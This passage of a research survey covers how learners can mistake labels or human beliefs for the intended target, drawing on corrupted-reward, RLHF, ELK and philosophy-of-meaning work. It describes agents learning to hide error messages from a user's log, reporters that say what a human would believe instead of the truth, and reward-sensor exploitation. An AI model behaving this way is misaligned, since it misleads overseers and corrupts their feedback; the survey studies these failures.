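A learner can also model the shared errors. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each judge's score as an effect of the answer's true quality and of other hidden factors, such as a bias toward long answers. They prove that a learner can recover these hidden factors from the scores, under certain assumptions about how the judges' scores depend on one another. On 12 benchmarks, their method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges' scores.

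But the calculation doesn't show which factor is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues pick the one that causes the strongest variation across all the judges. If length affects every judge's scores more than truth does, that factor will be length. When the strongest factor may not be quality, one of their alternatives is to use a small set of human-rated examples, which will help if the human raters don't share the judges' bias toward long answers.

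Human preferences have a similar gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers reward models that estimate an average reward r for each answer and a spread s, which reflects how much opinions of the answer vary. Comparisons between answers can't determine r and s, because the predicted preferences stay the same if every r increases by the same amount, or if every r and s is multiplied by the same positive number. The paper proves that two further probabilities for each answer are enough. For example, if an answer's value follows a bell curve, with an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, then r and s are both about 1. The reward model then has the scale of people's opinions right, but those opinions may still be wrong about the target.

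A learner can also accept a set of possible answers instead of a unique one. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) computes every set of judge error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including sets with correlated errors. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise recommends reporting a set of possible results when there isn't enough checked data on the agent in question, because a judge's error rates can depend on the record of actions it reads and so may differ between agents. Such differences are a serious problem for a learner that acts on its estimates. People may be right 90% of the time about objects brought in honestly, and do much worse once an AI is searching for whatever gets a yes.

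### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

More labellers don't help an agent that can learn about a situation only by being in it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that discovers that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. In the paper's model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the number the robot sees. The robot's *regret* is how much less true reward it collects than it would with full knowledge.

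They first prove an impossibility result: if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy. For any possible world, there is another in which each true reward r is replaced with 1 − r and the corruption is changed so that the robot still sees the same numbers. The robot will behave identically in both worlds, but its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The three labellers who might all be usually wrong present the same difficulty. The robot can't tell whether the shower's reading is false, or whether the shower really is wonderful and the low reading for baking cakes is false.

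Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier. They assume that designers can guarantee some states are safe from corruption, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. The robot can reach any state and stay there, and many of the states are truly rewarding. Even so, an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward can fail. After exploring, it settles in the state whose observed reward best suggests a high true reward, and that state may be corrupt. They construct cases in which the average regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states without a safety guarantee. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1, and an ordinary reward maximiser does equally badly. Although the evidence-based agent isn't trying to corrupt its reward, it lacks the information to recognise corruption.

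*Decoupled feedback* provides that information by letting the robot learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good.

In a small example from the paper, there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the robot learns there. An ordinary robot reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Both readings may be right, or one may be wrong, so the robot can rule out only the case in which both are wrong. A robot with decoupled feedback learns about both states from each of them, and both times it reads 0 for the first and 1 for the second. These values must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

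In general, the robot can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get feedback about it either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With two corrupt states, feedback from five states is enough, because at least three are uncorrupted and will give the same value. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then falls to zero over time.

Stories meet this condition fairly well, because people can tell them almost anywhere, about almost anything. So do careful human evaluations that the robot receives back in the lab. Watching what people do is less reliable, because their actions mostly give information about nearby states. In one of the paper's examples, a robot always sees a person trying to stay in a certain state, and she succeeds half the time. Either she wants to stay, or she is trying to leave and the robot's sensors misreport her actions there.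 Both explanations fit everything the robot sees. If it considers faulty sensors less likely, it will stay in that state forever, even if she hates it.

When decoupled feedback isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent choose at random among states with high observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the environment is easy in the sense above, average regret is at most about 0.06. This limits the damage, but the agent doesn't learn which rewards are true.

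The number q counts only the places where the robot's information goes wrong, which suits a sensor that fails in the shower. Every viewpoint is corrupt if the robot carries a broken receiver from room to room, or if people everywhere hold the same mistaken belief about showers. Everitt and colleagues note that their impossibility result applies again when corruption is consistent everywhere, and that irrational supervisors call for different assumptions, such as a model of human error. Decoupled approval, a later training method, also separates acting from being judged.

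### Making people smile

A learner can also find out where labels come from by changing the process that produces them. The post *Problems with learning values from observation* describes a world in which happiness depends only on the concentration of a brain chemical called Utopamine, and people smile only when it exceeds 3 parts per million. A learner that tries to predict happiness will notice that smiling goes with it, and may conclude that smiling partly causes it. An AI that acted on this conclusion would try to make people smile.

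According to one reply, observation can sometimes reveal more. If each quantity also varies for independent reasons, smiling and happiness will be unrelated among people with the same level of Utopamine, but Utopamine and happiness will still be related among people who smile equally. The learner can then conclude that smiling doesn't affect happiness directly. It still can't tell whether Utopamine causes both or whether smiling raises Utopamine, which then causes happiness, though timing might settle that.

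This test requires measuring Utopamine, but a learner can't measure a latent target. It could instead get randomly chosen people to smile and check whether they become happier. But the post's author had hoped an AI could learn values just by watching, so that nobody would have to let an untrusted AI act on the world.

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, show what a learner can gain from ordinary actions. They consider a prosthetic arm that receives signals from its user's brain, where nobody has told it which signals mean that she is satisfied. Sorting the signals into groups isn't enough, because they fall into several natural groupings and the learner can't tell which one reflects satisfaction. Xie and colleagues assume that the signal carries information about a hidden reward, that it depends on nothing else about the action or the situation, and that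 random actions usually fail. The learner then looks for a policy and a decoder, which translates signals into rewards, that together maximise

(success rate of the policy − success rate of random actions) × D.

Here D is the average decoded reward after a success minus the average after a failure. If one action in ten is right, random actions succeed 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a correct decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A policy that always fails, with a decoder that decodes failure as success and success as failure, scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The learner can therefore reject the reversed solution, which the three labellers' correlations could not rule out. With only two actions, both solutions score 0.5, so the learner can't distinguish them.

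The assumption that the signal depends only on the reward rules out tampering, since an arm that could stimulate the electrode directly would change the signal without satisfying anyone. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes this assumption by letting the signal depend on both the reward and the action. Once those two are fixed, the signal still can't depend on the situation.

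People can also explain their labels. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) attaches stated reasons to people's preferences, to help a reward model separate the features that caused a preference from those that only accompanied it. The benefit extended to the whole dataset even when three quarters of the comparisons had no stated reason. Because the reasons come from people, they can't expose a fake that those people don't recognise.

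### Looking for what stays the same

Designers can also collect labels in several settings and look for relationships that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a well-known method of this kind. The learner converts its inputs into a representation Φ and puts a classifier w on top. It may use only representations for which the same w is the best possible classifier in every training environment. In symbols, if Rᵉ is the prediction error in environment e,

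w ∈ argmin over v of Rᵉ(v ∘ Φ), for every e.

Suppose people in one office smile when they are happy, while people in another smile because their manager tells them to. A classifier that relies on smiles would need different weights in the two offices, so the method should drop smiles and keep Utopamine.

The method is less dependable than this example suggests. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the method's main guarantee covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes how the method and related ones can fail when relationships are nonlinear. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that the method can miss the natural invariant relationship even in simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training.

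Separating target from label poses a further difficulty that better algorithms wouldn't remove. If every environment has a labeller who presses a button to record the label, the button press predicts the label more stably than the strawberry does, so a learner that looks for invariance will select the press.

Designers would have to vary the label channel itself to make the strawberry the stable predictor. They could replace the button with a microphone in some environments and use labellers who fall for different fakes, so that no single device or person predicts every label. But the learner could still adopt the concept "whatever gets recorded as a positive label here", which remains invariant however many channels there are. As with Cohen's camera, each change makes the unwanted concept more complicated without ruling it out.

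### What a robust agent must have learned

An agent that copes with many such changes can't be relying on correlations alone. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a precise version of this claim. Their agent makes one decision to maximise a given utility function, and they study how well it does after interventions on its environment. Each intervention sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and the agent knows which intervention has taken place.

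Their theorem concerns an agent that decides optimally under every such intervention and every random mixture of them. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, someone who saw all the agent's decisions could reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret when that regret is small.

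The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent gains 1 for accepting a strawberry, loses 1 for accepting anything else, and gets 0 for rejecting an object. Experimenters tell it that they will leave the usual process alone with probability p and otherwise put a scarf on the pedestal. The agent should accept if p × P(strawberry) exceeds 0.5. If it starts rejecting objects when p falls below 0.625, its decisions imply that P(strawberry) is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Similar tests on other variables show which ones affect which.

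The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. For example, data on how often labels and features occur together don't generally show which causes which. A learner that has to handle changes in either must work out the causal direction from interventions, data on the changed environment or further assumptions. The theorem also requires robustness to interventions on every variable, and agents that cope with fewer changes may have learned only part of the graph.

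The theorem also doesn't determine what the agent wants. Richens and Everitt assume the utility function is known and don't consider changes to it. They also prove that an agent with an accurate causal model can find the best policy for *any* utility function over the variables in that model. An agent could therefore use the same model to grow strawberries or to get the button pressed.

In the strawberry example, the theorem gives a stronger guarantee about the wrong agent, the one whose utility depends on predicting the label. The button press, the labeller's belief and the strawberry itself all influence the label, so to be robust, this agent must have learned how strawberries lead to labels. If an agent's utility depends on recognising strawberries instead, the variables that influence it are upstream of the strawberry, such as the farm and the placer. The theorem doesn't require this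 second agent to know anything about the labeller, although the agent needs that knowledge to see through a forged label.

The 2024 proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions, so it doesn't cover an agent pressing the button itself. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, shows the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when decisions affect the utility through the environment. Even with that extension, the result would concern what the agent knows, and its goal would still come from somewhere else.

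| Extra information | Condition | What the learner can recover | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more labellers | Errors are independent given the target, and people are usually right | Each labeller's accuracy, and the probability of the target for each object | If one fake fools everyone, the learner recovers "looks like the target" |
| A few trusted examples | The trusted raters don't share the other labellers' errors | Which hidden factor is quality | Raters share the errors, or the examples don't cover what a new agent does |
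| Decoupled feedback | Each state is observable from a safe state or from more than 2q states | The true reward of every state | The same corruption affects every viewpoint |
| The learner's own actions | Feedback depends only on the hidden reward, and random actions usually fail | How to read the feedback, and a good policy | An action changes the feedback directly |
| Labels from varied environments | The environments are diverse enough, and for the main guarantee the model is linear | Features that predict the label in the same way everywhere | The button press is also a stable predictor |
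| Robustness to every simple intervention | The utility function is fixed, and decisions don't affect the environment | A causal model of whatever influences the utility | The same model serves a label-seeker and a target-seeker |

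## Which of the label's many causes does the learner end up valuing?

A learner could have an accurate causal graph of its labels, in which the button press is only an effect, and still end up valuing the wrong thing, because the press has many causes. When a labeller approves a strawberry, the causes include the farm, the fruit, the light that reaches her eyes, her belief that she is looking at a strawberry, and whatever made her want strawberries. The designers want the learner to value only one of these. A learner that no longer values the button press might value the labeller's belief instead, and then a convincing plastic strawberry would still count as a success.

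### What the user believes happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the people giving feedback don't see all of the AI's work. In RLHF, which developers use for most chatbots, people compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns from their choices.

In one example, an AI agent has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics cards, and the user judges the result from a log. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with an extra instruction that throws away any error messages. If the attempt fails and the error messages were thrown away, the log doesn't mention CUDA, just as if the agent had never tried.

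As an invented example, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, no attempt 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −3, and that half of all attempts succeed. An attempt that leaves errors visible is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, and one that hides them is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1.5. But the user can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. If p is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log shows neither success nor an error, she values that log at −3p, which is better than a visible failure whenever p is below two thirds. If p is 0.1, hiding errors appears to her to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 2.85. Her feedback therefore trains the agent to hide its errors, although she would always prefer to see them.

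In general, let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, O(s) what the user observes of it, and B her beliefs about what happened given what she observed. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so with enough comparisons it learns, up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all sequences s′ that might have happened.

This is the value of what the user thinks happened. The learner values one of the label's causes rather than the label itself, but that cause is the user's belief about what happened.

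Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an agent trained on G_obs can go wrong, neither of which requires it to intend anything. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better than the truly best policy would, and the user overestimates it by more. In *overjustification*, it gives up real value to keep the user from underestimating it. For example, an agent might fill the log with details the user doesn't want because she would assume from a short log that it had done nothing. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. Suppose that what the user sees depends only on what happened, that the policy RLHF selects is not among the truly best ones, and that the truly best policy is not among those RLHF could select. They prove that the selected policy must then show deceptive inflation,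 overjustification, or both.

This happens when the user's expectations don't match the agent's behavior, which training keeps changing. Poor visibility alone isn't enough to cause it. If the user knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, her feedback would be right on average even if she saw nothing.

Telling the learner what the user believes lets it look for the G that would lead someone with those beliefs to give this feedback. In four small tests with a simulated user, this method found the best action three times and ordinary RLHF never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. But more than one G can fit the same beliefs and feedback. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that it did, her feedback will be the same whether both kinds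 of success are worth 6 or an open success is worth 5 and one with suppressed errors 15, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. A learner that settles on the second pair of values will hide errors even though it knows exactly what she believes.

The feedback therefore does not rule out any change to G that averages to zero under the user's beliefs, if some reward function could produce it. No such change exists in the example with the overlong log, so the learner can recover what the user values. In such cases, small errors in its model of her beliefs cause only small errors in G. But designers would need to know those beliefs, which vary from person to person.

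### What people want and how well they pursue it

Even with complete information, people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a hidden reward function R and a hidden *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. If π is the behaviour, the pair must satisfy p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer wouldn't help.

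Take a man who keeps putting off the dentist and gets toothache. Several pairs explain everything he does.

| What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| Healthy teeth and little pain | Fairly sensibly, but he gives too much weight to discomfort today |
| Nothing at all | He would behave this way whatever he wanted |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment | Perfectly, by taking the best immediate action |
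| To avoid exactly what he does at each moment | As badly as possible, by taking the worst immediate action |
| Bad teeth and plenty of pain | Like the man in the first row, but with every aim reversed |

The last row works for any planner p and reward R. Let −p be the reversed planner, which does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person who wants the opposite and plans backwards behaves identically.

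Most people would throw out everything but the first row for being contrived. The usual way to make that precise is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann formalise as K, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Surprisingly, it doesn't help. A program that outputs any correct pair needs only a few more lines to compute the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. A few lines after that turn the behaviour into the second row's planner, which ignores the reward. So for every pair that fits,

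K(planner that ignores rewards, no reward) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. The true pair can't be simpler than the silly one by more than c. The third and fourth rows have the same property, and the reversed pair is within c of the original in both directions.

They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the silly ones, so a learner that prefers simplicity would reject it. Their evidence is that human irrationality is full of detail. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the true planner would have to reproduce the size of each effect. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and even change their minds about it. This part of the argument is mostly qualitative, as they admit, but the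 reversed pair and the tie don't depend on it.

A label is also a piece of behaviour. A labeller who approves a plastic strawberry may want real strawberries and have made a mistake, or she may want anything that looks like a strawberry. To choose between these explanations, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that can't be learned from observation. Estimating the accuracy of three independent labellers already required one, that people are right more often than not. That assumption also rules out the man who wants bad teeth, but not the man in the third row, who succeeds at everything he wants. People guess each other's wishes reasonably well, so they must share assumptions strong enough to rule him out too. Designers could try to identify those assumptions and build them in.

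### Eating vegetables for taste or for health

Suppose Alice makes no mistakes and sees everything relevant. She chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to work out why. If she enjoys vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she loves ice cream but eats vegetables for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this case to separate *terminal* goals, which people want for their own sake, from *instrumental* goals, which they want as a means to something else.

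It may seem harmless to confuse the two, since an AI that gets rewarded for useful steps would presumably take the steps a person would take. Marklund and colleagues construct a small world in which the result is as bad as it can be. It has three states:

- a *common state*, with a reward of 0, which an agent that tries to leave escapes with only a small probability ε at each step;
- an *instrumental goal*, with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on;
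- a *terminal goal*, with a large reward M, after which the agent falls back to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100. A full round takes 100 + 1 + 1 = 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, and no policy does better. Now suppose the agent's reward function is correct except that the instrumental goal gives 5 instead of −1. Under this function, going round would earn (5 + 100) / 102 ≈ 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible in this world.

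The extra reward could easily come from the way people think about the future. The *value* V of a state measures how good a person's prospects are from there, including rewards still to come. Here the instrumental goal has a value about 97 higher than the common state, since the terminal goal is one step away. If the learned reward mixes true reward and value,

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V,

then in this example any β above roughly 2% makes the agent stay at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues prove the general version: whatever minimum degree of mixing one assumes, the agent will get stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

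Ordinary reward learning can produce far more than 2%. It assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by the rewards inside the clips, but people also care about the state in which each clip ends. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the final state. They prove that the learned reward will equal V plus a constant if every comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons connect all the states. β is then 1, which means the learner has replaced reward with value entirely. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

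An assistant that learned from someone's approval of each deposit into a savings account for a house could make the same error and keep saving without ever buying the house. The error is most dangerous when the end is valuable but rare and the means is unpleasant but easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues expect this in many realistic settings, but their proof covers only the three states, and they think learned rewards will seldom be an exact mixture of the kind they define. A learner could allow for the value of the final state when it interprets people's choices, but it would have to do so very accurately, because even a little mixing can cause the error.

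### Concepts that the AI may not have

So far the learner has always had the right variable somewhere in its model, but John Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that it might not. He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country he rarely thinks about, and he doesn't notice. If he does see mass graves, it will probably be in pictures of news broadcasts. When he ranks those worlds low, the AI may learn that he wants genocides to go unreported.

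So far the AI has only confused a person's belief with the facts, like the agent that hid its errors. Wentworth also asks what to do if someone values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to *believe* that they are. But ghosts don't exist, so an AI that tries to make them happy has nothing to act on.

Ghosts are an extreme case of people valuing things they infer rather than observe directly. People also value trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from the light and sound that reach them. Wentworth models a person as an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility depends on latent variables in the person's own model of the world. The person cares about the true values of these variables, even ones they will never learn. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily. In a later comment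 on the post, Wentworth gives the example of paying to have one's name etched on a plaque on a spacecraft. The customer would certainly mind somebody leaving the name off at the last minute, even though they would never find out.

An AI trying to help can then use the person's model of the world, which may be wrong and lead to bad predictions, or use a better model of its own, in which the variables the person values may not exist. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

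The learner can't determine what a person values just by watching what she does, even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose her utility is f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃), and nothing she does affects X₁, the happiness of people she will never meet. She would make the same choices if f₁ were zero. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a person's values can be hidden relies on irrationality, but this example only requires that some of her values never affect her choices.

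Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions instead of the outcomes also has limits, because she can't foresee everything an action would lead to, and some actions may not fit into her model at all. Wentworth mentions how hard it would be for a premodern thinker to judge a plan that involves genetic engineering.

The problem is less severe for ordinary objects. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and anyone who examines one tree learns something about the others. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model of the world could find that pattern, because it is useful for prediction. "Strawberry" probably works the same way, but it is much less clear whether "friendly" or "fair" does.

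One reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* suggested a way to define such a utility function, noting that a person is also a learner, who starts with a rough model and is prepared to fill it in. In this proposal, the person has a simple, fixed vocabulary of states, and every detailed theory of the world comes with a map ι from its states into that vocabulary. If r assigns a utility to each state in the vocabulary, then a detailed state s is worth r(ι(s)), and the person can change theories while keeping the same values. An AI could inherit the person's prior along with r, and still outperform the person because it has better sensors and a computer. This clarifies what a solution would look like, but someone still has to find the map, and an inaccurate one could send plastic strawberries to "strawberry".

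### What makes an inner variable stand for the fruit?

Suppose a trained learner contains a variable, perhaps a pattern of activity in a neural network, that switches on when a strawberry is on the pedestal and also when a certain pattern of light is present. To say that the learner values strawberries, we need a reason to call this a strawberry variable rather than a light variable. Philosophers have had the same difficulty with brains. They call the fruit a *distal* cause and the light a *proximal* one, as Cohen did with his box and camera.

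Fred Dretske's answer was that the learner should have several ways to detect the same cause. If it can detect strawberries only by sight, its variable tracks the light at least as closely as it tracks the fruit. If smell, touch or a chemical test can also switch the variable on, it will sometimes come on in the dark. The variable then no longer tracks any particular look, and the fruit is the cause that all these methods share. The standard objection is that the variable still tracks the presence of any one of a list of signs, such as a strawberry's look, smell or feel, and a plastic strawberry satisfies that list. Dretske replied that a creature that keeps learning will pick up new signs, so the variable keeps tracking the fruit but doesn't track any fixed list for long. A critic can still say that it always tracks "whichever signs the creature is using at the moment".

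To meet Dretske's condition, a learner would need physically different sensors that feed the same variable, and it would need to keep learning new signs of strawberries while using that variable in the same way. An image classifier that has stopped learning meets neither requirement. A fixed set of images switches its variable on, so that set is a good candidate for what the variable stands for.

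Jerry Fodor proposed instead that the variable stands for the cause that the others depend on. Plastic strawberries switch the variable on only because real ones do, so if real strawberries stopped working, plastic ones would stop too. But a learner could stop falling for plastic and still respond to fruit. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. It explains why the variable doesn't stand for fakes, but a common objection is that it fails to rule out appearances. Fruit switches the variable on only through its appearance, so if the appearance stopped working, the fruit would too. By Fodor's own test, then, the variable seems to stand for the appearance. He can answer that no single appearance is essential, but then he needs Dretske's several routes and faces the objection about lists.

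On Fodor's account, a learner must be able to stop responding to a fake while still responding to the fruit. Designers could roughly check this by telling the learner that an object came out of a mould and seeing whether the variable switches off. If the variable stood for the labeller's belief, it would stay on as long as the object fooled her. The check is rough because Fodor's condition concerns what would happen if a link broke, and retraining a network to break one link may disturb others.

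Other philosophers, among them Ruth Millikan, look at what a state was *selected* for. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood kept animals alive. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply the idea to a man who sees a snake. His experience represents a snake and not a thin strip of black, red and yellow because his ancestors lived among dangerous snakes and benefited from recognising them. The usual objection uses the example of a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly every small dark moving thing its ancestors met was a fly, then selection favoured catching flies and snapping at small dark things equally, and their history doesn't settle which of the two the frog's signal represents. Millikan replies by looking at the part of the animal that uses the signal, in this case the frog's stomach, which gets nothing from small dark things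 that aren't food.

Cappelen and Dever warn that this account doesn't transfer directly to AI systems, which don't reproduce or face predators. But training resembles selection in that it keeps whatever worked. When a learner is trained on labels, agreeing with the labeller works, even when she has been fooled. On the most natural reading, then, the variable's function is to track her approval, so it stands for that rather than for fruit. To give it the function of tracking fruit, designers would need cases where the fruit and her approval differ and the training signal follows the fruit. For instance, they could have a cook make jam from whatever is on the pedestal and score the learner on the jam.

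### Meaning what the labeller meant

Cappelen and Dever adapt a different theory for classifiers. They imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that output an assessment of her credit risk. They argue that she won't find out by studying the network's calculations, because what an output stands for depends on its history and surroundings.

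Cappelen and Dever build on Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone far along the chain can use the name to refer to that person while being wrong about almost everything else about them. SmartCredit had no part in any naming and has no intention of using a word as others do, so Cappelen and Dever replace the naming with training. In their account, SmartCredit's output stands for high risk because people had marked its training cases as high or low risk, and it scored well when its output matched their marks.

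A programmer called Pat prepares the training cases and wrongly marks three customers, A, B and C, as high risk. The output might mean "high risk, or one of A, B and C" if it stands for whatever the marked cases really have in common. If it stands for what Pat meant to mark, it means "high risk" and the three labels are errors. The choice between these readings matters a great deal for value learning. Pat also makes up some customers. Nobody can check whether an imaginary customer would have defaulted, so those cases may teach only the property "someone who Pat thinks would be high risk", which is again the labeller's belief.

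Even the choice of scoring rule could slightly change which property a network ends up tracking. If a network gives a probability of 0.1% instead of 1% to something that turns out to be true, the penalty rises by half under one common rule (log loss) but by less than 2% under another (the Brier score). Cappelen and Dever prefer the interpretation that gives the network's users the most knowledge, so scores from two identical networks could mean different things at two banks with different lending policies. Their approach seems sensible for deciding what a bank may conclude from a score, but it won't help anyone predict what a network will do.

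If the labeller's intention determines what a learner's variable stands for, the variable stands for strawberries as long as the people who trained the learner had strawberries in mind. The variable in a network that responds to any red, seeded cone would then mean "strawberry", and the network would be wrong about plastic ones. Cappelen and Dever describe a similar gap in a detector trained on photographs of stop signs. We can infer from its training only that it responds to *some* structural property that most of the positive examples had, and changes too small for a person to see can make such a system misclassify a picture. Whatever a variable like this meant, an agent that acted on it would fill the pedestal with objects that have the structural property.

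Still, it matters whether a learner is mistaken about strawberries or has a different goal, as long as the difference affects its behaviour. Kripke's speaker intends to use the name as other people do, so if someone tells him he has confused two physicists, he has a reason to change his mind. A learner with a similar disposition would treat its strawberry detector as a fallible guide to what the labeller meant, much as Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its description of Friendliness. SmartCredit lacks this disposition and matches the marks it received. To make it look for the facts behind those marks, designers would have to train it separately to do so.

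## Do neural networks represent the target or the labeller's opinion of it?

If a labeller never makes mistakes, a network that has learned to predict her opinion gives the same answers as one that has learned the facts. To tell the two apart, experimenters need cases where they know that the labels, or whatever usually accompanies them, differ from the facts. They can then check whether a network's answers match the facts.

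### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, is the best-known statement of the problem. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One network, the *predictor*, is given a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera would show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best.

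Some of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a false picture. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, so its calculations should contain the information that the diamond is gone. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of extracting such information.

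The obvious method is to add a second output, the *reporter*, which draws on the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the building and they can see everything that matters. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do perfectly in this training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
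- The *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

In easy cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favor either one. If a person mislabels even one case, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. The strawberry and button examples had the same problem, but here the learner already has the information the designers want.

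More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case. They search for one through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a way it could fail. One proposal was to favour reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random number to pick one of the possible worlds that a person would find consistent with the video, so its answers vary a lot even though it is still a human simulator.

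Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) stated the problem formally with causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They too say that one natural but undesirable way for a trained agent to generalise is to give answers that humans would evaluate as true. But a counterexample shows only that a method can fail, so experiments are needed to find out what networks actually learn.

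### Containing, separating and using

Experiments on this question can support three different conclusions, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

A network *contains* information about the target if someone who has the true answers can recover them from its internal activity. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input.

A network *separates* the target from the label if it has distinct internal signals for the two. One test is to fit a probe only on cases where target and label agree, then check whether it follows the target where they differ. This is a harder test because the probe isn't trained on the true answers for cases where the two differ.

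A network *uses* the information if its output depends on it. The diamond predictor contains the fact that the thief has the diamond, and it might separate this fact from the video. But if its reporter is a human simulator, people will still hear that the diamond is safe.

### A spoon behind the patient's head

Work on reward models shows that a network's accuracy on labels is weak evidence of what information it uses to predict them. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots on three tasks: reaching for a point, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they used a known true reward to generate 52,326 preferences between pairs of attempts. They trained a network to learn a reward from these preferences, then trained a robot to maximise the learned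 reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

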